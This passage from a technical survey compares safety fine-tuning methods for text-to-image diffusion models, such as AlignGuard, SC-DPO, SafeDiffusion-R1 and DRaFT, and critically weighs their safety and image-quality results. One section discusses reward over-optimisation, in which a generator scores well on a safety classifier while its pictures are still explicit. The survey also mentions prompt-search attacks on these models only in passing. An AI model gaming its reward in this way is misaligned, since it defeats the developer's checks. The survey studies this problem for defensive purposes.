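The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so it can also fall when the model gets worse at both images. If the error on the safe image rises from 0.12 to 0.13 and the error on the unsafe one rises from 0.13 to 0.18, the difference is 0.01 − 0.05, or −0.04 again. The loss is 0.127, as before, although the model now denoises the safe image less accurately than at the start.

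The error on the safe image cannot go below zero, so in this example it can fall by at most 0.12, while the error on the unsafe image can rise without limit. Wallace and colleagues note that increasing the error on the rejected image lowers the loss, but they did not measure how this affects picture quality.

An unsafe image also contains many harmless things, such as a room, daylight, faces and hands. A model that gets worse at denoising the whole image may get worse at those parts too, and the damage can spread to harmless prompts because they use the same weights. Human ratings improved in the Wallace study, so this damage isn't inevitable. But the rejected images in that study, which came from Pick-a-Pic, had little in common except being less popular, whereas those in a safety dataset share features such as bare skin and blood. Pushing the model away from the same features thousands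 of times may do more harm. Because the pairs are fixed before training, the loss is also never computed on images that the changed model generates.

Fine-tuning a generator only on the preferred images, without the rejected ones, can make it worse. Wallace and colleagues found that any amount of such training on Pick-a-Pic degraded SDXL, because weaker generators had produced the images. Training on the same pairs with the Diffusion-DPO loss improved SDXL, because the model could learn from how the preferred image differed from the rejected one, even though both were below its own standard.

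### AlignGuard's two losses and seven experts

Liu and colleagues first released AlignGuard under the name SafetyDPO. It applies the Diffusion-DPO loss twice to each pair in CoProV2, the dataset of unsafe captions and positive rewrites:

L = L_DPO(x⁺, x⁻, c⁻) + L_DPO(x⁺, x⁻, c⁺)

The safe image x⁺ is preferred in both terms. The first term uses the unsafe caption c⁻ as the prompt, so the model learns to draw something other than what the caption describes. This could teach it to disregard prompts in general, so the second term repeats the comparison with the safe caption c⁺, which x⁺ matches.

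Liu and colleagues tested the second term by removing it when training Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID on COCO captions worsened from 71.0 to 74.8, CLIPScore (multiplied by 100) fell from 32.3 to 30.8, and the share of unsafe images from CoProV2's test prompts rose from 7% to 16%. The choice of preferred image mattered as much. Replacing the safe counterpart with a black picture gave 21% unsafe images and an FID of 85.4. Replacing it with a warning sign gave 16% unsafe images, though the FID of 70.0 and CLIPScore of 33.1 were slightly better than with the safe counterpart.

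The team noticed that results got worse as it added more harmful concepts to a single training run, so it trained seven separate LoRAs of rank 4, which it calls experts, one for each of CoProV2's categories of harm. On one graphics card, training each expert took about two hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for SDXL.

The experts were less specialised than their name implies. On sexual prompts, 11% of the hate expert's images were still unsafe, compared with 16% for the sexual-content expert. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm, and that some hateful prompts contain sexual slurs.

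Using all seven experts at once can make them interfere with each other, and running them one after another multiplies the computing time. Co-Merge, the team's merging rule, combines them into one LoRA of the same size. All seven have the same structure, so each unit (or neuron) in one has a counterpart in the other six. The rule works in three steps:

1. Run 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over the categories, through the model with each expert in turn, and record how strongly every neuron responds.
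2. For each neuron and prompt, note which expert's version responded most strongly.
3. Build the merged LoRA by copying each neuron from the expert that came out strongest on the most prompts.

If the violence expert's version of a neuron gives the strongest response to 40 prompts, and no other expert's version does so for more than 25, the merged LoRA copies that neuron from the violence expert without averaging. With the merged LoRA, between 4% and 9% of images in every category were still unsafe, compared with 16% to 22% for a single LoRA trained on all categories together.

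The table compares versions of AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Model Soups averages the experts, and TIES is another published merging method.

| Version | Unsafe images, CoProV2 | FID | CLIPScore × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| Model Soups | 14% | 69.8 | 33.4 |
| TIES | 9% | 79.8 | 28.9 |
| Co-Merge with 10 prompts | 8% | 70.7 | 33.4 |
| Co-Merge with 100 prompts (standard) | 7% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
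| Standard, but rank 2 | 8% | 68.7 | 32.9 |
| Standard, but rank 8 | 3% | 73.4 | 31.9 |
| Standard, but rank 16 | 3% | 77.7 | 31.0 |

The conflict between safety and utility is clearest when the LoRA rank changes. A higher rank adds trainable weights, and from rank 2 to rank 8 the model becomes safer while both measures of utility get worse. Going from 8 to 16 worsens FID by another four points without lowering the unsafe rate further. The standard settings are also not obviously the best. Merging with ten prompts instead of 100 raises the unsafe rate by one percentage point but avoids almost all of the drop in CLIPScore.

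Small differences in this table may be noise, however. After training on a tenth of the dataset, 10% of the generated images were unsafe, compared with 17% after training on half. Liu and colleagues call this the expected decline with less data, but if the decline were steady, training on half the dataset would have produced far fewer unsafe images than training on a tenth. Differences between training runs could explain the result, in which case a gap of one or two points means little.

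### AlignGuard's results and the claim of seven times more concepts

Liu and colleagues applied AlignGuard to three generators. They tested safety on CoProV2 and on two sets of prompts written by people, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, and tested utility on 3,000 COCO captions.

| Model, before → after | CoProV2 unsafe | I2P unsafe | Unsafe Diffusion unsafe | FID | CLIPScore × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
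| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 52% → 16% | 69.8 → 71.0 | 33.5 → 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 55% → 17% | 70.5 → 72.0 | 35.0 → 34.1 |
| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 47% → 11% | 68.9 → 75.2 | 35.6 → 34.7 |

AlignGuard removed between two thirds and seven eighths of the unsafe images on prompts quite unlike its training captions. Training also reduced the success rates of four automated attacks that search for innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, from 43% to 67% on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 down to 7% to 12%.

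FID worsened slightly on the two older models but rose by 6.3 points on SDXL, about five times as much as on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and colleagues describe their results as consistent across models, which is true of safety but not of FID. SDXL dates from 2023 and is the newest model on which any method in this section has published measurements, so the small increase on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not carry over to current generators. The FID values are high partly because they were computed from few images, which raises FID, and they are not comparable with the values near 28 that Friedrich and colleagues obtained from 30,000 images.

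The paper's best-known claim is that AlignGuard can remove seven times more harmful concepts than earlier methods. The figure is the 723 concepts in CoProV2 divided by roughly 100, the number above which the team says earlier methods damage the model. Some of the team's experiments support the comparison. When the researchers gave all 723 concepts to UCE, a method that edits the weights directly, the unsafe rate fell to 2%, but FID rose to 245 and CLIPScore fell to 3, so the model no longer produced usable pictures. ESD-u, which fine-tunes the denoiser to avoid named concepts, reached an FID of 117. For the main comparison, the team gave these methods only the seven category names to keep them working. On CoProV2, 22% of images were then still unsafe with ESD-u and 33% with UCE.

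However, 723 is the number of concepts in the training data. Liu and colleagues measured unsafe images by category and did not check whether the model had lost each concept. Removing many of them completely would be a fault, because the list includes "knife", "fighting" and "leftist", and a good generator should still be able to draw a bread knife or a trade union meeting. On 8,000 prompts built on 200 concepts that are not in CoProV2, the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 41% to 6%. This suggests that the model learned to avoid broad visual features of harmful scenes, which a count of concepts measures poorly. That is good for safety, but it makes it more important to check what happens to harmless pictures with similar features, and COCO captions describe few such pictures.

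Liu and colleagues measured diversity with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look, on 2,100 pairs of outputs. LPIPS stayed at 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on SDXL. The paper also measures quality with FID and prompt fidelity with CLIPScore, so it covers all three parts of utility. It has no question-based or object-based fidelity test such as TIFA or GenEval, no human ratings, and no harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones.

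### Weighing safety against human preference

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that AlignGuard loses quality because its training is mostly about safety. Their method, SC-DPO, ranks the two images in each pair by a combined reward:

R_λ(x, c) = R(x, c) − λ · C(x)

R is PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will like for a given prompt. C is a penalty that rises with how harmful the image is, and λ sets its weight. The image with the higher combined reward becomes the preferred one, and training uses the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss.

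λ therefore affects training only through the labels. Suppose that an unsafe image has a PickScore of 21.0 and a cost of 5, and its safe counterpart has a PickScore of 20.6 and a cost of −1 (all invented numbers). With λ = 0.05, the unsafe image wins by 20.75 to 20.65, and the model learns to prefer it. With λ = 0.15, the safe image wins by 20.75 to 20.25. Once λ is large enough for the safe image to win in every such pair, raising it further changes nothing for those pairs, and the method becomes very similar to AlignGuard.

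Ruan and colleagues computed the cost C with a small network trained on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. The training data was 80,000 pairs of images, and GPT-4o judged which images were harmful and which image in each pair was worse. Part of the training loss pulls the costs of all harmless images towards their average. Without it, small differences in cost between two harmless images could outweigh the difference in how much people like them.

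The training set, SCP-10K, has 7,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 harmless pairs from Pick-a-Pic. For a harmful pair, SDXL generates the unsafe image, GPT-4 rewrites the prompt in milder terms, and SDXL edits that image to fit the new prompt instead of starting again from noise. The two images keep much the same layout, so the pair isolates what made one unacceptable more precisely than two separately generated images would.

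SC-DPO also gives extra attention to hard pairs, those on which the model makes little progress. For each pair i, it stores the losses from the last m training steps and computes their average fall:

vᵢ = (Lᵢ at the start − Lᵢ at the end) / (m − 1)

If vᵢ stays below a fifth of the batch average, the pair counts as hard. The method then tries several alterations of the pair's images, such as sharpening or shifting the colours, and chooses the one that most changes the gradient (the direction in which training would move the weights). It adds the altered pair to the current batch and keeps the original for later. The main experiments do not isolate how much this mechanism contributes.

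### SC-DPO against AlignGuard

Ruan and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used the sexual prompts from the NSFW-56k collection and safe prompts from Pick-a-Pic, HPD and DrawBench.

| Measure | Base model | AlignGuard | SC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images, sexual prompts from I2P | 31.9% | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Unsafe images, NSFW-56k | 57.1% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| CLIPScore × 100, COCO | 26.6 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
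| CLIPScore × 100, Pick-a-Pic | 27.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| CLIPScore × 100, HPD | 29.4 | 27.6 | 28.8 |
| CLIPScore × 100, DrawBench | 26.8 | 26.0 | 26.5 |
| ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic | 0.161 | −0.106 | 0.282 |
| ImageReward, HPD | 0.130 | −0.080 | 0.233 |
| ImageReward, DrawBench | −0.014 | −0.168 | 0.032 |

These figures show a clearer decline in image quality with AlignGuard than its own paper does. ImageReward scores, which reflect human appeal, fell on all three sets of safe prompts. Liu and colleagues did not measure human appeal. AlignGuard's FID on COCO was also worse than SC-DPO's, at 22.3 compared with 19.4. Ruan and colleagues give no FID for the base model, probably because they used its images, rather than real photographs, as the reference set.

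SC-DPO raised ImageReward above the base model's level, but its safety training may still have made its images worse. The method also trained on human preferences, which would be expected to raise the score by itself. Its training images also came from stronger generators than the model being trained. Those for harmful prompts were generated by SDXL, and those in Pick-a-Pic by a test version of SDXL and by Dreamlike, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the Wallace study, imitating images from better generators was enough to improve Stable Diffusion 1.5. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a third model on only the harmless pairs and subtract its gain from SC-DPO's. CLIPScore, which the method did not train for directly, fell slightly on three of the four sets.

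On sexual content, the ranking of the two methods depends on the prompts and on which body parts the researchers count. Ruan and colleagues used NudeNet to count exposed body parts, and on NSFW-56k they found 303 for SC-DPO and 470 for AlignGuard. Those totals include feet, bellies and armpits. For breasts, genitals and buttocks alone, SC-DPO had 68 and AlignGuard had 37. On the sexual prompts from I2P, SC-DPO had fewer of these as well, with 4 compared with AlignGuard's 30.

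Outside sexual content, the evidence favours AlignGuard. SC-DPO lowered the average share of unsafe images across all seven I2P categories from 35.5% to 17.1%, but the SC-DPO paper leaves AlignGuard out of that comparison. Liu and colleagues reported a drop from 36% to 11% with AlignGuard. The two teams used different numbers of prompts, but their base rates are close enough for a reasonable comparison. With SC-DPO, the unsafe share for illegal activity rose from 10.2% to 19.8%, and Ruan and colleagues think their dataset may contain too few examples of illegal activity. I2P was also one of the sources of prompts for training the safety cost model, so it isn't a fully independent test.

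Raising λ improved safety but reduced prompt fidelity, as expected. When λ rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the unsafe share on I2P fell from 26.0% to 22.1%, while CLIPScore stayed at about 26.5. Raising λ again to 0.25 lowered the unsafe share only slightly, to 21.5%, and reduced CLIPScore to 26.0. These results support the team's choice of 0.15. But 22.1% is five points higher than the 17.1% in the main comparison, which used the same λ, and the paper does not explain the difference.

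The SC-DPO paper measures utility with FID, CLIPScore, LPIPS and four estimates of appeal: PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. It treats lower LPIPS as better quality, so the LPIPS result does not measure diversity across seeds. Its main results also do not test object counts or positions. The only other model it covers is Stable Diffusion 1.4, for which it shows sample images but no measurements.

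### DPO-Kernels

Kaippilly Mana and colleagues changed the loss itself. DPO-Kernels, which they trained on the hateful and non-hateful images of DETONATE, adds a term that compares the embeddings of the prompt and the two images. With the most successful of their similarity functions, the radial basis function, this term is

γ · (d⁻² − d⁺²) / 2h²

where d⁺ and d⁻ are the distances from the prompt's embedding to those of the preferred and the rejected image, h sets the scale and γ the weight. The term rewards the model when the preferred image is closer to the prompt than the rejected one. The team also replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with alternatives, of which the Rényi divergence worked best.

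On SDXL, this combination lowered the toxicity score from 0.31 to 0.12, while plain Diffusion-DPO lowered it to 0.19. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the combination lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.11, and plain Diffusion-DPO lowered it to 0.17. The combination also raised CLIPScore from 0.325 to 0.450 on SDXL and from 0.347 to 0.465 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while plain Diffusion-DPO left it unchanged on both.

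The rise of more than a third in CLIPScore, a measure of prompt fidelity, is hard to interpret as an improvement for users. The test prompts come from DETONATE and therefore from hate speech, so a picture that leaves out the hate should match its prompt less well. The rise may partly reflect the added term, which directly rewards similarity between the embeddings of prompt and image. The team's other measure of image quality, CMMD, resembles FID but uses CLIP's features, and it also improved, from 0.93 to 0.60 on SDXL. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues report no FID, no measure of diversity across seeds and no results on harmless prompts, so their experiments cannot show how much DPO-Kernels reduces utility.

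## Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

Training on pairs uses images the developer chose beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces new images throughout training, a reward function scores them, and each update makes high-scoring images more likely. The developer needs prompts and a way to score the results, but doesn't need a safe counterpart for each unsafe image. The scores also apply to the current model's images rather than an earlier version's. The main danger is that the generator may learn to produce images that score well but that nobody wants.

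### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

The usual approach treats each denoising step as a decision and the denoiser as the policy, the rule for making those decisions. Each decision is the next, slightly cleaner image, and it depends on the prompt c, the step number and the current noisy image. The reward r(x₀, c) arrives only when the image x₀ is finished.

The decisions must be partly random, or there would be nothing to compare. At each step the denoiser supplies an average μ and the sampling procedure adds noise of size σₜ, so the next picture has the log-probability

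log p_θ(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c) = −‖zₜ₋₁ − μ_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖² / 2σₜ² + constant

Training changes the weights in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

Reinforcement learning can train an image generator by making every step that led to an image more likely, in proportion to the image's reward. Black and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as DDPO. DPOK, from the same year, added a penalty for moving away from the original model.

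The formula doesn't use the derivative of r, so the reward can come from any program that returns a number, including a classifier that outputs only yes or no. But all of the roughly 50 steps receive the same reward. If a naked figure took shape between the tenth and fifteenth steps, the other 45 are penalised equally. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, criticise most earlier methods for this. Their own method scores the picture several times during generation, but it trains a small separate controller and leaves the generator frozen, so anyone who downloads the weights could leave the controller out, as with a filter.

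### DRaFT and the swimsuits

When the reward is a neural network, a developer can calculate how each pixel affects the score and trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) and called the method DRaFT. They trained a LoRA for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and raised its scores from an aesthetic classifier more than 200 times faster than DDPO did. Tracing the effect through only the last few steps worked better than tracing it through all 50, because the gradients exploded over many steps.

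A short safety experiment used a classifier of sexual content as the reward and "swimsuit" as an example of an ambiguous prompt. The original model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits. After fine-tuning, it drew swimsuits laid flat.

Both pictures match the prompt, and the second is safer. But the model now interprets the word more narrowly, and a user who wants a swimmer at a pool may not get one. This is predictable when the reward depends only on the image, because removing the person raises the score even if the user wanted a person in the picture. Clark and colleagues give no figures for the experiment and no results on other prompts, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

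### A reward that steers the prompt

SafeDiffusion-R1 keeps the prompt in the reward but shifts the prompt's meaning. Kumar and colleagues start from HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, which turns images and texts into vectors of length 1. The ordinary reward is the similarity between the image vector z_I and the prompt vector z_T, which would reward pornographic images when the prompt is pornographic.

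To prevent that, the team wrote two short lists of phrases, called anchors. The five safe anchors include "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". The three unsafe ones all describe sexual content. The safety direction is the difference between the average vectors of the two lists, scaled to length 1:

v = (z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe) / ‖z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe‖

If z_T · v is negative, the method treats the prompt as unsafe and replaces its vector with

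z_T′ = (z_T + α · v) / ‖z_T + α · v‖

where α, the steering strength, is 0.5. The reward becomes z_I · z_T′. For a harmless prompt it stays z_I · z_T. The generator still receives the original prompt in either case, so over time it learns to answer an unsafe prompt with a safe picture.

Written out, the steered reward is a compromise between the prompt and the anchors:

r = (z_I · z_T + α · z_I · v) / ‖z_T + α · v‖

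As an example with invented numbers, suppose an unsafe prompt has z_T · v = −0.2, which makes the denominator 1.025. An explicit picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the prompt and −0.45 to the safety direction. A clothed version of the scene has similarities of 0.24 and 0.05. The ordinary reward is higher for the explicit picture, at 0.30 versus 0.24. The steered reward is higher for the clothed one, at 0.26 versus 0.07, and it still increases when the picture matches the rest of the prompt, such as the room or the lighting.

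The anchors are the nearest thing this method has to a constitution, and a developer could rewrite them in a minute, but they can't include reasons or exceptions. How the method treats an anatomy drawing depends on whether its prompt scores above or below zero. The paper is also inconsistent about how it uses this test. Its equations steer only unsafe prompts, but its pseudocode steers all prompts, which would pull harmless pictures towards the anchors too.

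### From four rewards to a change in the weights

SafeDiffusion-R1 uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method developed for language models, to update the image generator's weights based on rewards. GRPO generates several images for the same prompt and compares each image's reward with the group's average. Earlier methods often trained a second network to predict the expected reward, and *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) notes that GRPO is more efficient because it doesn't need one. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO brought the method to image generation. Flow models such as FLUX normally follow a fixed path from noise to image, so Flow-GRPO replaces it with a random one.

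The advantage of image k in a group is

A_k = (r_k − r̄) / (s + δ)

where r̄ is the group's mean reward, s its standard deviation and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take four images with rewards of 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32. The mean is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.045, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps behind the first two images less likely and those behind the last two more likely.

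Normalisation removes the scale of the rewards. In this method, harmless prompts typically earn 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit pictures under a steered prompt earn less than 0.08. Kumar and colleagues argue that without normalisation, unsafe prompts would dominate training and cause overcorrection. Normalisation also makes very small differences count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.257, 0.259, 0.261 and 0.263 produce the same four advantages as evenly spaced rewards much further apart, even if all four pictures are equally safe and equally good.

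Two further devices keep each update small. For every denoising step, the method computes the ratio ρ between the step's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that drew the image. It then maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.0001, an image with a positive advantage stops influencing a step once that step has become 0.01% more likely. The second device is a penalty of 0.5 × [(ρ − 1) − log ρ], where the bracketed term estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

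As the paper defines ρ, both devices compare the model with a recent version of itself, so they limit how fast it changes but not how far it drifts from the base model over 300 rounds of training. The Diffusion-DPO loss always compares the model with a frozen copy of the original.

The team applied all this to Stable Diffusion v1.4, training a rank-4 LoRA with about 2.4 million weights. The training prompts were about 1,900 requests for nudity, written by the language model Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless ones about objects, counts, colours and positions. A full run took about 72 GPU hours.

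### The results belong to two different models

The abstract of SafeDiffusion-R1 reports that the method lowers the share of inappropriate images to 18.07% and the number of nudity detections to 15, but no single model achieved both. The version with safe and unsafe anchors produced the 18.07%, and a version without the safe anchors produced the 15 detections. The paper's table gives both figures for the I2P prompts. NudeNet counted exposed body parts, and the classifier Q16 checked images for the seven categories of harm.

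| Measure on I2P | Base model | Safe and unsafe anchors | Unsafe anchors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts detected | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Breasts, genitals and buttocks alone | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| Inappropriate images, overall | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.2% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
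| Hate | 44.2% | 16.0% | 30.7% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.0% | 40.4% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.1% | 39.6% |

The version with both kinds of anchor is clearly better. Without the safe anchors, the model was no better than the base model on illegal activity and harassment. The version with both kinds had more nudity detections, but almost all of the extra ones were feet, bellies and armpits, and the two versions were practically equal on breasts, genitals and buttocks.

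Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop in violence, hate and self-harm to generalisation, since the training prompts were mainly about nudity. That is partly true, but the reward covers more than nudity. The safe anchors mention violence, gore and weapons, so the safety direction probably points away from those too. This would also explain why the benefit shrank when the team removed them. The paper is also not entirely clear about the training prompts, because elsewhere it says its main approach is a version that used over 30,000 prompts on many kinds of harm.

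The paper's claim to beat every earlier method is also uncertain. In its comparison, AlignGuard has an overall rate of 19.82%, but all five category rates listed for it are higher. Liu and colleagues, who developed AlignGuard, measured 11% to 12% on I2P.

Someone who downloads an openly released generator can choose among many sampling procedures, and a safeguard might work with only one of them. On 2,258 nudity prompts, the average unsafe score fell almost to zero with all nine procedures the team tried.

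### Whether the model kept its utility

Kumar and colleagues conclude that their method improves safety without sacrificing the original model's capabilities. Their main evidence is the model's GenEval score.

| GenEval task | Base model | Nudity and GenEval-style prompts | Nudity prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 97.8% | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Two objects | 39.7% | 61.4% | 43.9% |
| Counting | 31.6% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
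| Colours | 74.7% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Position | 3.0% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Colours of two objects | 5.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Overall | 42.08% | 47.83% | 44.12% |

The rise to 47.83% is weak evidence about the effect of safety training, because this version was also trained on 7,100 harmless prompts that resemble GenEval's. For those prompts, the reward measures only how well the picture matches the text. Training on them without any nudity prompts might have raised the score as much or more, but the team did not report that comparison.

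The version trained only on nudity prompts is better evidence. It gained two points overall, which is close to what chance could produce with 2,212 images and one training run. Read cautiously, this suggests that safety training did no measurable harm to this kind of prompt fidelity, which is still a good result given how far the model's nudity detections fell.

FID on 3,000 COCO prompts worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, and to 48.50 for what appears to be the version without safe anchors. Several concept-erasure methods in the same comparison stayed within four points of the base model. CLIPScore barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.311.

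Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise in FID mainly to their training setup. The model trained on its own synthetic images, while FID compares its output with real COCO photographs, so they interpret the rise as a change in the distribution of images rather than a loss of quality. They add that some rival methods achieve a low FID by producing less diverse or smoother images.

The first part of this is plausible, and the choice of reward model may have contributed. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 generally produced more colourful and less photorealistic images. That shift would raise FID without making the images ugly, though it would still be a loss for someone who asked for a photograph. The remark about diversity is less convincing, because a collapse in diversity would normally worsen FID, which also reflects the spread of the features. The paper supports its view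 with sample images but has no human ratings or measure of diversity across seeds.

### How the reward determines the cost

The team also compared several rewards. The table gives FID and the average unsafe score that NudeNet assigned on nudity prompts. The FID values are much higher than those above, even for the base model, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful. "Match and mismatch" is a reward that rises with similarity to harmless prompts and falls with similarity to unsafe ones.

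| Reward | Harmless training prompts | FID | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 90.91 | 0.99 |
| Match and mismatch | 2,000 | 91.84 | 0.700 |
| Match and mismatch | 7,000 | 99.59 | 0.246 |
| Match and mismatch | 100,000 | 93.27 | 0.816 |
| Match and mismatch, plus a penalty from LLaVA | 7,000 | 103.40 | 0.151 |
| Penalty only | none | 167.49 | 0.018 |
| Steered reward | 7,000 | 98.52 | 0.002 |

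The pure penalty multiplies the similarity between the image and the unsafe prompt by −1. A clothed person in the room the prompt describes still resembles the prompt somewhat, so the score keeps improving as the picture loses its remaining content. The model ended up drawing blurred, structureless images that matched no text, safe or unsafe. The steered reward avoids this because it gives the model something to draw. It produced a far safer model than the match-and-mismatch reward did on the same number of prompts, with almost the same FID.

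LLaVA, the vision-language model in the table, is the closest to the judge in Constitutional AI. Kumar and colleagues subtracted 5 from the reward whenever LLaVA matched an image to an unsafe description. Safety improved, but FID rose by about four points and some images were distorted. The team attributes the loss of quality to the penalty being abrupt and non-differentiable. Non-differentiability cannot be the reason, because this kind of training never uses the reward's derivative.

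Because advantages are calculated relative to the group average, an abrupt penalty on one image can distort the advantages of the others. If LLaVA flags the first of the four images from before, the rewards become −4.80, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32, and the advantages about −1.73, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60. The three acceptable images then get almost the same advantage, although one matches its prompt clearly better than the others. If LLaVA flags all four, the penalty cancels out and the model learns nothing about safety from the group. A smaller penalty, closer to the range of the other rewards, would preserve more of the information about quality.

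The choice of anchors had an even larger effect. One version replaced the short lists with a varied set of anchors written by ChatGPT, and its GenEval score fell to 10.8%. The paper does not explain the drop. The length of the list is unlikely to be the whole cause, because another version also used a long list, according to the appendix, and scored 48.8% on GenEval, with nudity in 0.5% of images. That version trained on the 30,000 prompts about many kinds of harm, and its list included safe phrases such as "a cute animal photo" and "a cozy indoor scene".

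### Classifiers as the source of the reward

Other projects take the reward directly from a classifier of sexual images. In *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the reward

r(x) = 1 − p(x)

where p is the probability of sexual content according to a public detector. They addressed the blame problem with a critic, a network that looks at an unfinished picture and predicts its final reward. The advantage at each step is the actual reward minus the prediction at that point. Suppose an image ends with a reward of 0.1. If the critic expected 0.5 at step 10, the advantage there is −0.4. If it already expected 0.1 at step 30, the advantage is 0, and the later steps get no blame for a figure that was there before.

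The fine-tuned model had 40 nudity detections on I2P, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 in the same paper. Of the 40, 26 were breasts, genitals or buttocks, so the gap to SafeDiffusion-R1 is wider than it appears from the totals. Automated prompt rewriting raised the attack success rate from 0% to 9.67%. CLIPScore was 30.27, about one point below Stable Diffusion v1.4's.

That is a small loss for a model trained only on unsafe prompts, with no reward for matching them. The shape of the reward may explain why this model did not collapse as the pure-penalty version did. A detector's probability cannot fall below zero, so once a picture is plainly harmless, changing it further earns little extra reward. Even so, Vysotskyi and colleagues warn that nothing in their training explicitly protects the model's harmless abilities. In a related experiment on removing single objects, the model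 still drew other objects recognisably in 81.64% of cases, compared with 96.35% for the best rival method.

*ForceForget* (2026) uses two scores from one classifier, a positive weight on "neutral" and a negative weight on "porn", and takes its unsafe training prompts from a small pool of words such as "nudity" and "erotic". *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies GRPO to the newer Flux models and switches during training between a reward for removing the concept and one for good images on unrelated prompts. It reports results at or near the best published for its main erasure tasks. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), a later paper that describes the method, writes the combined reward as

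R = λ_erase · r_erase + λ_quality · r_quality

For nudity, the first part comes from a detector of sexual images. The second is the CLIP similarity between image and prompt.

All of these classifiers have fixed categories and cover little beyond sexual content. A developer with a written constitution would need a judge that can read it. Among these projects, only the SafeDiffusion-R1 experiments tried a model of that type, using a penalty from LLaVA.

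### Over-optimising the reward

A reward only estimates what the developer wants, and a generator trained hard enough will find ways to score well without meeting the developer's aim, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Clark and colleagues deliberately produced an example by training Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts such as "mouse" with a reward for getting an image classifier to label the picture as a cat. The animals acquired cat-like textures but kept almost the same shape, so a person would still see a mouse. A safety classifier might similarly give a good score to a picture that is still explicit, which Vysotskyi and colleagues name as a limitation of their own method.

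Both they and Kumar and colleagues tested with a different classifier from the one used in training. This gives only partial protection, because classifiers can share blind spots. Q16 and HPSv2, for example, both build on CLIP.

Rewards meant to protect utility have the same weakness. When Clark and colleagues trained directly on CLIP similarity, the scores rose, but the images got worse after many steps. This is a reason to be cautious about the quality term in FlowErase-RL, and about using CLIPScore to evaluate any model trained on a similar reward.

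Over-optimisation can also greatly reduce diversity. When DRaFT trained with an aesthetic reward, the images first improved and then became very similar to one another. Adding random disturbances to the reward model did not prevent this. Rewarding differences between images made them more varied, but also overly stylised.

Clark and colleagues trained a LoRA with the preference model HPSv2 as the reward and used another preference model, PickScore, to check whether the improvement was real. Multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1 after training preserved more of the PickScore gain than stopping early or adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Doing the same to a safety LoRA would move the model back towards the base model and probably restore some unsafe images along with the lost variety.

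## Erasing forbidden concepts from the denoiser

Concept erasure changes a generator's weights so that it can no longer draw a named concept on request. The developer needs only the concept's name, not image pairs or a reward, so the safety principles are reduced to a list of words. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) used a list of 20 entries for unsafe content, including "hate", "suffering", "blood", "weapons" and "cruelty". Like CoProV2's categories, the list omits exceptions, so "blood" covers a poster for blood donors as well as a murder scene.

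Four methods from 2023 and 2024 (ESD, UCE, RECE and MACE) established the approach, mostly on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Newer papers use them mainly as baselines.

### ESD: training towards the opposite prediction

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used what a model already knows about a concept to remove it. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), aims for the distribution

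P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

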